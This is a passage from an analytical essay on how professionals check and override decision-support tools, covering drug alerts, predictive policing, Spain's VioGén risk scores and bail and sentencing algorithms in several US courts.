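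Evidence that more alerts cause more overrides is suggestive but weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. This may be because busy wards have more alerts and also tire nurses more. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, an override became more likely with each additional alert. But many of those alerts were for drugs the patient had taken before, and a clinician who knows that a patient tolerates a drug has good reason to dismiss a repeated warning.

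The obvious remedy is to remove alerts that rarely matter. One large academic medical center averaged 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four useful alerts per admission, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted it more readily. A stricter requirement, such as the nearly hard stop in Philadelphia that made prescribers phone the pharmacy, would have been impractical at 48 alerts per admission.

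Cutting alerts can also remove warnings that patients need. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Clinicians there may have underestimated these warnings rather than grown tired of alerts in general. If so, showing more clearly how dangerous an interaction is might work better than showing fewer alerts.

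## Keeping a view independent of the tool

An employer that asks a person to check a tool hopes the person will catch its mistakes. Success depends on the person's skill and attention, but also on whether the person and the tool make different mistakes.

### Two checkers who each miss 10%

Suppose 1,000 files each contain a problem, and two checkers each miss 10% of the problems. The first checker misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the problems get past both. If the two always miss the same files, the second checker adds nothing and 10% get past. Most real pairs fall in between. If the second checker misses half of what the first missed, for example, 5% get past.

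The share of problems that both checkers miss is the share the first misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. A second checker who misses more problems overall can therefore be more useful, if they catch more of the ones the first missed. If the first checker misses 100 of 1,000 problems, a second who misses 30%, independently of the first, leaves 30 undetected, while one who misses only 10%, but always the same ones as the first, leaves all 100. These figures assume that a file is corrected whenever either checker objects, which also means more false alarms.

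Two checkers' errors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about the same file. Complete independence is rare, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the simulated primary care consultations described earlier, when doctors couldn't see the software's wrong suggestions, their diagnoses still matched them in 40% of cases.

The agreement rate between two checkers is a poor guide to whether they are independent. Two independent checkers who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them, and on more as their accuracy improves. Near-total agreement can therefore mean either that both are accurate or that one is copying the other.

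A professional can lose independence by seeing the tool's advice before forming a view, by acting on the advice in ways that shape the tool's future data, or by relying on the same information as the tool.

### Who gives an opinion first

An employer can deal with the first problem by making professionals answer before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a custom version of GPT-4, a model much weaker than those of late 2026. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then read the AI's analysis and decided whether to revise their answers. Both groups had to consult the AI, so the trial compared two forms of required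 use.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI, a baseline taken from the AI-second group's first answers rather than from a separate control group.

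This is weak evidence against asking for an independent answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so most physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The researchers also planted no errors in the advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians who answer first are better at rejecting wrong advice. In the group that answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician read the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The same comparison isn't possible for the other group, because those physicians recorded no earlier answer. A hospital that wants to know how its tool changes decisions therefore has a reason to collect first answers, even if they don't improve the final ones.

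The AI's diagnoses were not independent either. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyze the case before considering those answers. The researchers examined 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case in only 3% of cases. Many physicians who thought they were getting a second opinion were probably seeing their own diagnoses repeated. The sample is small, and the researchers ran this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the difference is large. Software could avoid the problem by withholding the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

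### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software can shape officers' views even if they form them before looking at its map, which makes those views a weaker check on the software. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a month, and officers usually record 10 of them on normal patrols and 20 with extra patrols. One month, by chance, they record 11 in the first district and 9 in the second. The software sends extra patrols to the first, where officers now record 20 offenses, against 10 in the second. The first district appears to have twice as much crime, so the software keeps the extra patrols there. An officer who doubts the prediction will find that both the records and their own experience support it, because both come from the same patrols.

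In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published algorithm from PredPol, then a leading vendor of place-based prediction, to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm repeatedly selected areas where police had already recorded many drug crimes, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When they simulated patrols increasing recorded crime by 20% in the selected areas, its predictions of crime there rose over time.

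In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model to show why this happens. If the software learns only from crimes that officers discover where it sends them, it can end up sending them to the same area almost every time, whatever the true crime rates. To correct this, the researchers proposed giving less weight to crimes discovered in places the software was already likely to choose. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop in their model but did not remove it.

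The main objection is that Lum and Isaac chose the wrong crimes. PredPol said that it did not predict drug offenses and relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so extra patrols should add few burglaries to the records, and may even reduce the number by preventing some. The objection is strong for burglary but weak for offenses that the police mostly discover on their own. Relying on victims' reports can also bias predictions. In a 2021 simulation based on Bogotá, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found that software can miss high-crime districts where victims rarely go to the police. This bias comes from the data rather than from a feedback loop, but an officer who checks the map against the same reports won't see it either.

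A field experiment in Los Angeles offers some reassurance. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues reported in 2018 that the ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm and days when human analysts chose the areas. The analysts also worked from police records, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm was no worse than they were in this respect. Feedback could still have affected both. The simulations show that a feedback loop is possible but do not measure how large it is in a working police force. The clearest real example is the points system of Operation LASER in Los Angeles, in which every stop raised a person's score.

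### Shreveport, Chicago and what came after

The two best-known independent evaluations of predictive policing tested tools far simpler than today's. In one of them, in 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used statistical forecasts of property crime in some randomly chosen districts and normal methods in others. Priscillia Hunt and colleagues at RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and some districts did not carry out the plan as intended. The result therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts were poor or officers used them poorly.

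In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders and colleagues compared people on Chicago's list of those at risk of gun violence with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, a tool meant to protect people also added arrests to their records, and later checking the list against arrests would have made it look more accurate than it was.

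Several police forces have since given up such tools. Los Angeles ended Operation LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Chicago retired its list around the same time. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, and interest in those continues. In August 2025, the British government announced a project to map where crime is likely to happen.

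Spain's national police also dropped VeriPol, software that looked for signs of lying in the text of robbery reports. According to the University of Oxford survey, complainants in a pilot admitted that over 83% of the reports it marked as false were false. These admissions may not independently confirm the software's results. If officers pressed complainants harder after the software flagged them, the flag contributed to some admissions, and false reports that it missed would rarely come to light. The interior ministry stopped using VeriPol in October 2024 because its results were not valid in court. It has kept and expanded VioGén, its system for assessing the risk of violence by a partner or former partner.

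### VioGén and its shared information

Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), police must use VioGén in every case of this kind. An officer, never the victim, fills in the form, using information from the woman, the man, witnesses and documents where possible. Each of the four risk levels comes with protection measures that the police must provide. Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it, so an officer who thinks the danger is smaller must still follow the tool's result.

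The officer who reviews the score also supplied the answers it is based on. If a woman is too frightened to mention a threat, the software and the officer may both underestimate the danger for the same reason. The rule on raising the level allows for this problem by directing officers to information that the score leaves out. But they have to find that information first, and a low score may make the search seem unnecessary.

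In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation republished by The Star. An officer asked her 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Her neighbors, who had heard her scream, and staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble, told the Times that the police never interviewed them. They could have given the officer a view of her risk that didn't depend on one tired witness.

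Judges are supposed to be a further check, since they decide on restraining orders and receive the VioGén report with the police file. But a judge who relies on the score is not assessing the risk independently. In 2016, a judge near Seville denied a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

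Judges can do better when they use information that the tool lacks. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes a case in the Basque Country, where a different tool, EPV, rated a woman's former husband as low risk. The judge read the rest of the file and considered the risk high because the man was stalking the woman and her daughter, walking around their building and ringing the entryphone. The tool didn't take this into account. Reading the file takes time, though, and some judges there have to decide within an hour.

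The Basque tool also depends on the police judgments used to develop it. Its developers started with 1,081 men whose partners had reported them. Police officers classed 269 of the cases as severe and 812 as less severe, and the developers kept the 20 questions that best separated the two groups. If officers tended to underrate a type of violence that leaves no injuries, the tool would probably underrate it too. An officer who later agreed with the score would partly be agreeing with the officers who classified those cases.

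### Keeping the score 95% of the time

Spanish officials told the Times that officers accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organization that investigates algorithms without access to their code, argues that officers are handing the decision to the software. Both the audit and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) take the 95% figure from a 2014 study, and the ministry has revised the form several times since then.

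Even a current figure of 95% wouldn't prove undue deference, because officers can only raise the score. Imagine 1,000 cases in which the software gets 800 right, rates 150 too high and rates 50 too low. A perfect officer would notice all 200 errors but could correct only the 50 low ratings, so would keep the score 95% of the time. An officer who raised 50 scores at random would also keep 95%, but would correct only two or three of the low ratings.

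The figure may also hide some disagreement. Within a 72-hour limit, officers can complete the form as often as necessary before they send the final version to the court. An officer who doubts a low score can interview another witness, change some answers and get a higher score. If the officer then accepts the new score, the records may show agreement even though the officer questioned the first score, as a good checker should.

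None of this shows that officers check the scores carefully. A union told the Times that some officers handle more than 100 victims each, which leaves little time to look for evidence beyond the form. The ministry could test how carefully they check by asking them to record their own rating before they see the software's, as Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, recommended to the Times. This would show how often officers initially disagree with the software and how often they then change their rating to match it. Comparing the ratings with later attacks could show whether the officer or the software was right. Eticas instead proposes that officers justify every score in writing. That would avoid penalizing only those who disagree, but an officer who has already seen the score can easily write reasons for it.

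### Fifty-five of 98 homicides

The Times also examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry says 247 women have died this way since 2007, but declined to release all of their scores.

The figures suggest that women with higher scores were in more danger, even though 55 of the 98 women killed were in the lowest levels. Most women in the system had low scores, and in 2024 the lowest levels held 83% of active cases. If the score had nothing to do with the risk of homicide, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in those levels. This comparison is rough because it sets one year's active cases against deaths over more than a decade. It may also understate the tool's accuracy, since women with higher scores received more protection,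 which may have saved some of them. The ministry adds that some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment, or by a different partner.

The number of deaths also can't show undue deference without a record of what the officers knew. If an officer looked carefully and found nothing alarming, the low score was a tragic error, but the officer didn't trust it blindly. In a more troubling case, a police report said that Eva Jaular's former boyfriend had stuck a knife into the couch next to her and remarked on how well it stuck. VioGén rated her as low risk, and six weeks after the incident he killed her and their baby daughter. If officers knew about the knife when they accepted the score, they had a reason to override it. A review of individual files could establish how often officers accepted low scores despite knowing of such warning signs, which neither the 95%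 nor the 55 deaths can do.

### How well VioGén predicts

VioGén's developers designed it mainly to predict further attacks, which are much more common than homicides. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days. Police recorded another attack in 14.3% of them. The form had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 35%, so it caught most of the repeat cases but also flagged about two-thirds of the women. Police recorded another attack against 17% of the flagged women and 9% of the others, so flagged women had about twice the risk, but five out of six had no further attack on record.

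Researchers often summarize such performance with the area under the curve, or AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who is not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The 2019 study found a modest AUC of 0.62. AlgorithmWatch reports values from 0.658 to 0.8 in a 2017 study by the team behind VioGén. Eticas notes that people who helped develop the system did most of the research on it, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the ministry withholds the formula and much of the data.

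Police protection makes all of these figures harder to interpret, because an attack that it prevents counts as a false alarm, as does a burglary that a patrol deters. VioGén therefore affects the data that researchers use to judge it. The software doesn't update itself from new cases, and its cut-off points stay fixed while it runs. But its developers use police data when they revise the form, so the same distortion could enter a later version.

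The ministry also points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may have contributed, but it was introduced alongside follow-up visits, protection measures and better information sharing between police forces, so the drop can't be credited to the score alone. None of these studies tested how well officers rate risk without the software, so they can't show whether the officer and the tool do better together than either does alone.

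### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which it had put into operation the previous October. The new protocol took effect on June 30, 2025. Most visibly, the software can no longer rate a woman's risk as negligible, a level that had covered 45% of cases according to Eticas. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledged that some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. Cases that would have been rated negligible now count as low risk. This removes a label that could reassure an officer or a judge too much, though it doesn't help anyone predict an attack.

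Other changes could make the checking more independent. Officers have to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), and under the protocol they are to compare different sources and mark as few questions as possible "don't know". For women at medium risk or above, they must reassess the danger within 15 days. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had known their score. A woman may know more about the danger than anyone else involved, so if she hears why the police consider her safe, she can point out what they have missed.

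Public figures don't yet show whether the overhaul has worked. AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026) reports that VioGén was following 106,972 active cases at the end of September 2026. By November 23, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. In 34 of these cases, no one had previously reported the man, so better checking of scores would probably not have helped. Eight of the other 13 women had a restraining order that the man violated, which may reflect a failure to enforce protection rather than to predict the danger. The essay doesn't give the 13 women's risk levels.

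In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical faults in both versions of the system (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). On December 3, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry is also preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. The next government will have to introduce it. Better questions should help both the software and the officers, but unless officers also record their own view before the score appears, the ministry still won't know how often they would have disagreed with it.

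## Using discretion to depart from the tool

Doubting a tool helps only if the professional then makes a better decision than they would have by following it. Discretion is the authority to choose among the decisions that the rules allow. A judge who considers a risk score, agrees with it and follows it has used her discretion, just as she would have by overriding it.

Institutions often count overrides because the number is easy to obtain. But as with drug alerts and VioGén scores, the override rate doesn't show how many overrides were right.

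### Eighty overrides in a thousand cases

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A judge overrides it in 80 cases. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 30 of her overrides correct an error and 50 create one, 880 decisions end up right, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A colleague with the same 8% override rate who corrects 50 errors and creates 30 raises accuracy to 92%.

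The first judge spots the tool's errors better than chance. Eighty random overrides would correct about 8 errors and create 72. She overrides 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations and less than 6% of its right ones. But the tool makes nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so her mistaken overrides still outnumber her corrections. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

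The balance therefore depends on the tool as well as the judge. In the table, the judge is assumed to keep overriding the same share of right recommendations and the same share of wrong ones as the tool changes.

| Tool right, out of 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she creates | Right after her overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 44 | 816 |
| 900 | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| 950 | 15 | 53 | 912 |

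Her departures from the tool do as much good as harm when it is right about 84% of the time. If an upgrade raised its accuracy above that, habits that once helped would do more harm than good.

Overriding the tool can improve accuracy when the judge has information that the tool lacks, but only if that information helps predict the outcome. Suppose the tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases counts missed court dates, and in 40 cases the judge can see from the file why the defendant missed one, such as a hospital stay. If she overrides the tool only in those 40 cases and is right in 28, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.6%.

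Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. If the first judge's 30 corrections each spared someone a needless stay in jail, and her 50 new errors each led to a missed hearing, some people would prefer her decisions to the tool's.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Counting the errors that overrides correct and create is harder in a real court, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can see what happens after a judge releases someone the tool would have jailed, but they can't tell whether a judge was wrong to jail someone the tool would have released.

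Looking only at released defendants can mislead in either direction. Judges may release the few high-scoring people whose files contain something reassuring. If those people behave well, that doesn't show that everyone with a high score would have. Researchers have dealt with this problem mainly by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see a score and by comparing judges who receive similar cases by chance.

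### Showing judges the score in Wisconsin and Utah

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (the nine-factor checklist) and a recommendation based on it in some cases but not others. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge did not have to follow the recommendation, so the trial tested the effect of providing a score rather than requiring judges to follow it.

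An invented example shows how random assignment helps measure whether a score reduces a judge's mistakes. Defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 get into trouble and 600 don't. With the score, the judge gives them to 760, of whom 150 get into trouble and 610 don't. Nobody knows how many of the others would have stayed out of trouble, so the total number of mistakes is unknown. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of harmless people. Ten more of them received signature bonds in the second group, so about ten fewer faced needless cash bail.

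In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this logic to 1,891 first arrests and found that the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The full counts in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was hidden and 25% when it was visible. A court that tracked only disagreement would have counted this drop as progress, even though the judge's accuracy had not significantly improved.

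Replacing the judge with the checklist would have made things worse, mainly because the checklist recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. No defendants had their bail set by the checklist alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, the checklist made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed hearings and new violent crime. A large language model, which must have been weaker than those of late 2026, also did worse than the judge.

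The researchers offer these interim data as an illustration of their method. The judge saw scores in about half the cases and may have applied lessons learned from them to the other half, which would make the scores look less useful than they were.

A later trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that these judges were much harsher than the same checklist's recommendations. When it recommended release without bail, they still set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% if they had. In Dane County, when the judge and the checklist disagreed, the checklist was usually harsher. The difference may be partly due to the local tables that turn scores into recommendations. Because of these tables, the tool that a judge overrides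 includes a local policy on how much risk to accept.

In the Utah cases where judges had not seen the score, police rearrested 14.0% of the defendants who received cash bail against the checklist's recommendation, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the checklist would have released. The raw percentages fit two explanations: the judges may have spotted riskier people, or cash bail may have disrupted lives and led to more crime.

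### Sixty-two judges against an algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city receive a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and details that the scores leave out, such as where the defendant lives. The algorithm is another points system. Judges can override it for any reason, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that they did so in 18% of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and jailed 12% of those it would have released, including people who did not pay their bail. Because the algorithm recommended release in most cases, more than half of the overrides were detentions, and nobody can directly observe what those defendants would have done if released.

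The researchers got around this by using the court's shift system, which assigns cases to its 62 judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their records show how such defendants behave when almost none are in jail. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below that score went free. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, since a judge who releases fewer people may see less trouble without being better at choosing whom to release.

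On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points among released defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same share of people at random. The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14 points.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again if the court released everybody, compared with 15.9% of those judges actually released. The rate would be lower, but the estimated number of cases would be higher because more people would be free. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and roughly 132 of them missed a hearing or were arrested again. With all 1,000 free, the number would be about 147. By this rough calculation, the court jailed 170 people to prevent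 about 15 cases, and those it jailed were less risky on average than those it released. The estimate for full release has a margin of about two percentage points either way, so the true number prevented could be close to zero or more than 30.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the checklist, but the two studies tested different things. In Dane County, the researchers evaluated the recommendations as given, including a local cutoff that led to a lot of cash bail. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm's ranking to choose which defendants to release, but kept the number released the same as each judge's. A tool can rank people well and still give poor advice because its cutoff is too strict. The places, judges and algorithms also differed.

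The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it significantly more or less often than the other judges, and the defendants for whom they overrode it looked similar on paper to those for whom the others did. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict which judges did better. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Skill seems to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm.

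The difference seems to come from how judges used facts outside the score. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges emphasized mental health, substance abuse and money. This evidence is only suggestive, but training might help by teaching judges which facts outside the score are worth considering.

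Public pressure changes how often judges follow the algorithm without making them better at choosing when to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the vote.

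### Young offenders in Virginia

Bail judges in that city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a release out of pity that ends in a missed hearing counts as a mistake. Sentencing judges have other legitimate aims, including rehabilitation and punishment in proportion to blame. An override may therefore be the right decision even if it makes a sentence less predictive of reoffending.

Virginia requires courts to complete a sentencing worksheet for some defendants but lets judges ignore its recommendation. The worksheet applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and whom the state's guidelines would send to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills it in, and if the score is low enough, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative punishment. Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines,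 but they don't have to give a reason for ignoring this recommendation, because it only adds a lighter option to the permitted ones. Courts did not always complete the required worksheet, and only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of a recommendation for an alternative punishment by comparing offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the recommendations, although they followed only 44% of them.

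The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for eligible offenders with changes for offenders the tool did not cover. Total incarceration stayed the same. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning, so harsher sentences for people without one canceled out the lighter sentences for people with one. There was no reliable fall in reoffending, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

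This was partly because judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only nine. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have long considered them less to blame because they are immature and impulsive. The score includes age only as a predictor of reoffending, so it leaves out this reason for leniency.

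Judges used their discretion to limit the tool's effect on young offenders. After the tool was introduced, the likelihood of incarceration for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their relative sentence length rose by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall. The judges' departures from the tool therefore favored young offenders but also sent others to jail whom the tool would have spared.

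Some overrides may not have been acts of mercy. The researchers inferred the judges' aims from the pattern of sentences, and prosecutors shaped many of those sentences through plea deals. Discretion also doesn't fully explain the disappointing results. Even a new tool that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so the gains would have been limited even if judges had followed every recommendation.

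### What judges say about their overrides

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. Each court used a different points-based tool, which judges were free to disregard. One of them, Judge Garcia, described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack cocaine. A long criminal record gave the defendant a high score and led to a recommendation of maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, which Garcia refused to follow. Even if the prediction was accurate, heavy restrictions may have been disproportionate to such a small offense.

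Esthappan later watched the same judge, Garcia, override the score in the opposite direction. A defense lawyer asked for the release of a man with a low score who was charged with battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. The score left out weapons, so she was using information it lacked, which many people would want a judge to consider. But neither the score nor her decision shows whether such a weapon makes a new arrest more likely. If it doesn't, her override rests on a moral view of the charge.

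Other judges objected to facts the scores did include. Judge Williams worried that counting unemployment or a lack of schooling penalized whole groups of people who were not dangerous. Several doubted high scores based on old criminal records.

A score can also leave out whether bail or detention would reduce the risk, because it only estimates the risk if the defendant is released without conditions. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would reoffend with or without cash bail, people who would not reoffend in either case, people whom cash bail would keep from reoffending, and people whom it would cause to reoffend. Two defendants with the same high score could belong to different groups. A judge who declines to set bail for someone it would not help may be right even if the prediction is correct. But nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, so judges can also be wrong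 about this.

Judges also gave less admirable reasons in the interviews. Judge Brown said scores were most useful when he had no time to read the file, which is when he would be least able to notice a mistake. Judge Hall admitted citing a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Esthappan concluded that judges cited scores when this protected them and otherwise set the scores aside, often with the phrase "despite the" score. Their fear of news coverage fits Stevenson and Doleac's explanation for judges' caution in Kentucky and Virginia.

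These are the judges' own accounts, and fewer than half of the 61 judges who handled such hearings in the four courts gave one. The study can't show how often each motive led to an override or whether the resulting decisions were good. Written reasons might not reveal the motive either, since a judge could write "the charge is serious" out of careful judgment or fear of newspaper coverage.

### A recommendation as cover

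If judges use risk scores to protect themselves, a change in the recommendation should affect their decisions even when they learn nothing new about the defendant. Kentucky's 2011 reform made it possible to test this, because judges there already had the scores when the state began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants while the method of prediction stayed the same.

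Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, for the defendants with the new recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk, subtracting the gap that existed between them before the change. The March 2024 paper reports a similar increase of around 50% for these borderline cases, while the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website (Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) reports 30–40%.

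If only information mattered, the recommendation should not have changed the decisions of judges who already had the prediction. Albright suggests that it made a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature's advice, but a judge who had ignored advice to be strict would have had no such excuse.

This interpretation is plausible, but some judges may have agreed to release just to avoid giving a reason. Albright's data also end in 2013, before most of the period in which judges drifted back toward their old habits. The result still matters for anyone counting overrides, because moving a cutoff turns the same decision from an override into compliance, and may also change the decision, even though no one knows more about the case.

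Sentencing in Virginia also changed unexpectedly after the state introduced a separate tool for sex offenders. The tool could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they had previously thought too risky for their careers, an explanation several judges also gave them.

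### The same score in different courtrooms

Kentucky's recommendation was identical for everyone with the same score, but white defendants gained more from it than Black defendants. Albright traces this mainly to differences between judges. Judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Two counties each have one judge and 100 defendants with the same score. In the first county, 80 defendants are white and 20 are Black, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Both judges start by releasing 30% of each race without bail. After the recommendation, the first judge releases 60% of each race and the second releases 40%. Across the two counties, 56% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants now go free without bail, up from 30%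 for both.

Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky also found that racial gaps grew after the reform, largely because some regions took it up more than others. The two studies agree more than their emphasis suggests. Geography stands out in Stevenson's study because it followed outcomes before and after the law as a whole, while Albright's draws attention to the unequal benefit because it compared people with equal scores and isolated the new recommendation. The gap still matters even if it arose largely from regional differences. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed areas may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover, in which case the area's racial makeup was part of why they followed it less often.

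In Virginia, some of the racial gap in sentencing came from judges' decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, partly because the worksheet counted employment and marital status. Judges were also more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. Stricter compliance would have removed the unfairness in leniency but not in the scores, and the simulations suggest it might have slightly increased the overall gap.

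Discretion can also narrow racial gaps. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges were more even-handed than the algorithm toward white and nonwhite defendants who posed the same risk, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. An audit that compared defendants with the same score within each courtroom could detect the favoritism found in Virginia. It would miss the gap in the two-county example, which appears only in comparisons between courtrooms.

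## Losing skill

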